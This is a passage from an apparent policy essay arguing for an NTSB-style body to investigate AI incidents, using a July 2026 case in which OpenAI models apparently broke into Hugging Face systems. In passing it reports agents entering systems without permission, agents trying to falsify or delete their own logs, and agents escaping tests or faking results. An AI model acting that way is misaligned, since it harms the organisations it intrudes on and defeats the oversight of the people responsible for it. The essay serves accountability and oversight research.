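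Boeing broke the same rule in 2024. The NTSB was investigating why a panel had blown out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January. At a press briefing in June, a Boeing executive gave reporters non-public information and suggested causes. The NTSB let Boeing remain a party to the investigation but cut off its access to the information investigators were gathering. It also barred Boeing from questioning other participants at the coming hearing and said it would subpoena the company to appear.

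These sanctions punish a company but don't retract anything it has published. They work partly because parties value early access to the evidence, which helps them fix faults and prepare for lawsuits. An AI developer already holds most of the evidence on its own computers, so exclusion would hurt it less. Investigators would also lose access to the engineers who could explain the records. An AI investigation body would probably need the power to impose fines as well.

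### Can parties steer the findings?

*Safety in the Skies*, a 1999 RAND study commissioned by the NTSB, warned that the party system contains a conflict of interest. The companies that help investigate a crash are often the ones that victims' families will sue, so they have a reason to direct attention away from their own products. Their experts may also know better than the investigators which tests would do that. RAND advised the NTSB to make more use of independent experts, including those at universities and government laboratories, but did not recommend abolishing the party system.

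In aviation, the parties' rivalry limits how far any one of them can skew an investigation. An airline may blame the manufacturer, the manufacturer may blame the crew, and the pilots' union will defend the crew. In the July 2026 incident, the obvious parties would have been OpenAI and Hugging Face, which both gained from describing the attacker as exceptional. An investigator would have needed parties with other interests, such as the owners of the other accounts the models entered or the researchers who built ExploitGym. Independent security experts could also have judged whether ordinary precautions would have stopped the attack.

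### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The closest US precedent in computing is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022 with members from government and industry. In 2023 it began reviewing a Chinese espionage campaign against Microsoft's email service. The hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to get into accounts at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary's account. The State Department, one of the victims, had noticed the intrusion and alerted Microsoft.

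In September 2023 Microsoft published a post saying that the hackers had most probably obtained the key from a file in which a crashing system had accidentally saved it. Microsoft then found no evidence that the file had contained the key, and in November it told the board that the post was inaccurate. It did not correct the post until March 12, 2024. In its report the following month, the board wrote that Microsoft made the correction only after the board had repeatedly asked about its plans for one. The board also found that the intrusion had been preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

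The victims could not have obtained this correction themselves, because only Microsoft could investigate how it had lost the key. Hugging Face was in a similar position over OpenAI's earlier warnings. The board helped because it kept asking questions after journalists had moved on, and because it could publish the answers.

The board managed this without subpoena power, but only because Microsoft cooperated. The Biden administration asked Congress to give the board limited power to compel evidence, but Congress did not. The board also had no fixed duty to investigate. A presidential order directed it to begin with the SolarWinds attack, but it never conducted that review.

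In January 2025 the incoming Trump administration dismissed the members of all the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was investigating Chinese intrusions into US telephone companies. Congress had never established the board in law, so officials could stop its work with a memo.

### Proposals for AI

Arnold and Llerena, who had analysed the gaps in the reporting laws, called in the Guardian for a new federal agency to investigate AI incidents. They argued that the harm had been limited so far, but that "luck is no substitute for the law". Common Dreams reported on their proposal in *'Urgency Is Real'* on September 8, 2026.

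A week later Altman named the NTSB and the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates air safety, as models worth copying. He told a conference that some accidents are unavoidable with a new technology and that the industry should learn from each one, according to The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026). He was endorsing aviation's practice of learning from accidents, which does not commit OpenAI to accepting subpoenas or letting a government agency control what it publishes during an investigation.

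Under METR's plan, as described by The Decoder, companies would systematically track incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead or review those investigations, with the power to run the models and analyse their training data. GovAI also wants mandatory independent investigations and notes that the EU's reporting rules do not require them.

Others want Congress to act first. On July 31, Public Citizen called for an immediate congressional investigation and asked lawmakers to consider independent oversight (*Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident*, 2026). In a September letter published by ARI (2026), advocacy groups asked for mandatory independent audits and binding safety standards. Audits could find weaknesses before an incident, but they would not replace an inquiry afterwards.

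In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) proposes a bipartisan commission of public and private members, citing the commission on the September 11 attacks as a precedent. She would also require embedded independent reviewers right away. The September 11 commission had subpoena power and published a detailed account, but it took about 20 months and then dissolved. A commission of this kind could design an investigation body, but it would be poorly suited to handling incidents that occur every few weeks.

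The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill in Congress, would let US officials order companies to shut down models that endanger lives or the economy, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*. Such an order would not in itself explain what had gone wrong. Investigators might need a locked copy of the model to find out.

The proposals also differ on whether investigators should assign blame. In his first letter to OpenAI, Rep. Casar wanted Congress to investigate the company's "culpability" and possible negligence. The NTSB leaves such questions to courts and regulators, partly so that witnesses will speak more freely. If an AI body tried both to find causes and to assign blame, engineers would have a reason to consult lawyers before talking to it.

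### Objections

The Trump administration has shown little interest in regulating AI, The News International reports. When Altman and Anthropic's chief executive called for a more measured pace of development, presidential adviser David Sacks told developers to "go ahead" without "pretending you need anyone else's permission". Sacks was responding to a proposal to slow development, and someone could reject that but still support investigating accidents. But the administration dismissed the cyber board's members, so it may not be eager to create a similar board for AI.

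Another objection is that the field is too young. Air-crash investigators can compare a failed part with its design standard, whereas AI researchers do not agree on how training produces misbehaviour. But aviation was also young in 1926, when Congress first made a federal department responsible for investigating air accidents. And some of the questions about July were quite ordinary, such as who received an alert and why the test continued.

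A new agency would have a different job from the FBI, the FTC, the state attorneys general and the several congressional committees already involved, none of which has to publish a full account of what happened. Police and regulators look for violations and may keep what they learn confidential, and members of Congress have struggled to obtain OpenAI's logs.

A stronger objection is that compulsion could reduce candour. OpenAI's researchers answered METR's questions freely, and the company disclosed facts that no law required it to make public. If compelled, it might send lawyers and release only what a subpoena named. The bar on using NTSB reports in damages suits is meant to reduce this problem, but claimants can still use the underlying facts. However, OpenAI's voluntary cooperation did not extend to the questions most likely to embarrass its managers.

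### Which power would correct which distortion?

An investigator with subpoena power could look for facts that the companies left out of their accounts. It could have questioned the people who let the June test continue, compared their messages with the July 21 post, and sought evidence from the owners of the other accounts. Subpoena power matters most when both companies want to hide the same fact, such as the neglected precaution in the earlier invented example.

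An investigator would need more than documents, and might have to rerun the model under safe conditions to learn whether it would repeat the behaviour or do something worse. METR's staff could not do this in August. OpenAI told them that its own researchers no longer had access to the prototype either.

A rule like the NTSB's, which limits what parties to an investigation can publish, would have stopped OpenAI from publishing its preliminary theory of the models' motive, which turned out to be at least incomplete. It could also have prevented the claim that the incident proved the models' abilities. A neutral official would have given the first briefing, without promoting a product or describing the event as a partnership.

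But copying the rule exactly would have done harm. Hugging Face had to tell its users to replace their access tokens, and other defenders needed its technical timeline. Because the rule would have covered the victim too, Hugging Face would have needed approval to publish that timeline. A better version would let both companies publish urgent security information and factual corrections at any time, but leave conclusions about cause, motive and significance to the investigator. Even this narrower rule would be easier to impose as a condition of party status than as a general ban on speech, which could violate the First Amendment. A company that wanted publicity enough could still give up its party status and talk, as Tesla claimed to have done.

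**Warnings would be harder to omit** if the law required developers to preserve records from the first sign of trouble. OpenAI says its responders kept the compromised software service's storage when they took the service offline on July 5. A legal duty would make this preservation routine and extend it to alerts, staff messages, prompts and copies of the models. The records would also have to be stored where the agents couldn't change or delete them, because some of the agents in July had tried to falsify or delete theirs.

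Preservation cannot help if nobody made a record. In the Alaska Airlines case, Boeing could not find documents showing who had removed and reinstalled the panel, and it had already recorded over the security video. AI developers would therefore need rules on what to log as well as what to keep.

The NTSB investigates without waiting for an airline or passenger to complain. An AI body could do the same, even when the victim is friendly with the developer, if certain events automatically triggered an investigation, such as a model entering another organisation's system without permission. That rule would have covered the incidents involving Hugging Face, the Australian Medicare portal and Anthropic's unnamed victims equally, once someone had reported them. Developers' reporting duties would have to be broad enough to include such incidents.

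An automatic trigger would also change what companies do beforehand. In the earlier example, full disclosure was worth 3 to the perpetrator and silence 5 − 10p, with p, the chance of a leak, at about 19%. Suppose the company also knows that an investigation is certain and has a 60% chance of finding the warning. Then

p = 1 − 0.81 × 0.40 ≈ 0.68,

and silence is worth about −1.8. The company would do better to disclose the warning itself. If officials decided case by case whether to investigate, as they did with the cyber board, a company could hope that they would choose not to.

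The body could review most cases briefly and reserve full investigations for the most serious. The NTSB handles more than a thousand aviation accidents a year, and most receive a short investigation by a small staff. The Decoder reported that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results. A permanent agency could handle that many in the same way.

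### Problems that would remain

An independent investigation would have been too slow to influence the first day's headlines about Hugging Face. If an inquiry had opened on July 21 and followed the NTSB's usual schedule, its preliminary report would have appeared around August 20, six days before OpenAI published its own report. By then, most readers had already heard that the models went "rogue". A short official statement in the first few days could have warned them which claims nobody had verified, but it would have had few facts to replace those claims.

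The final report would come much later. The NTSB needed more than 17 months to determine the probable cause of the Alaska Airlines blowout. An equally long AI inquiry starting in July 2026 would last until December 2027, and OpenAI would probably have replaced the models involved by then. The investigators could publish urgent recommendations earlier, as the NTSB does, but many decisions about new models would come even sooner.

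Some evidence would stay secret. An official report could not describe unrepaired flaws in detail or explain how to repeat an attack, and companies would ask the agency to protect trade secrets. But a public official, rather than the perpetrator, would decide what to remove. Readers would still have to trust that official, because they could not check the missing parts.

Expertise is scarce, and many of those who have it depend on the companies under investigation. METR takes no payment from OpenAI for its assessments, but it needs OpenAI's permission to do them. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire had declined. A firm that might sell itself to a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if it never acts on that reason.

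Wijk and colleagues relied on the perpetrator's own AI, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face. They noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. A public body would need its own computers, several models from different developers and enough money to hire people who could earn far more at an AI company.

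Politicians or companies could also capture an investigation body. A president might appoint board members who favour the industry, or remove those who do not. In May 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the NTSB's vice chairman, although the law allows removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Fixed terms and a statutory duty to investigate make interference harder but cannot prevent it.

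The body could also develop an incentive to publicize. An agency that investigates dangerous AI will win funding and attention more easily if the public finds AI incidents frightening. Its staff might sincerely come to emphasise the same capabilities that a developer wants to advertise. The agency should therefore publish as much of its evidence as it safely can, so that outsiders can check whether its account is slanted to suit its own interests.
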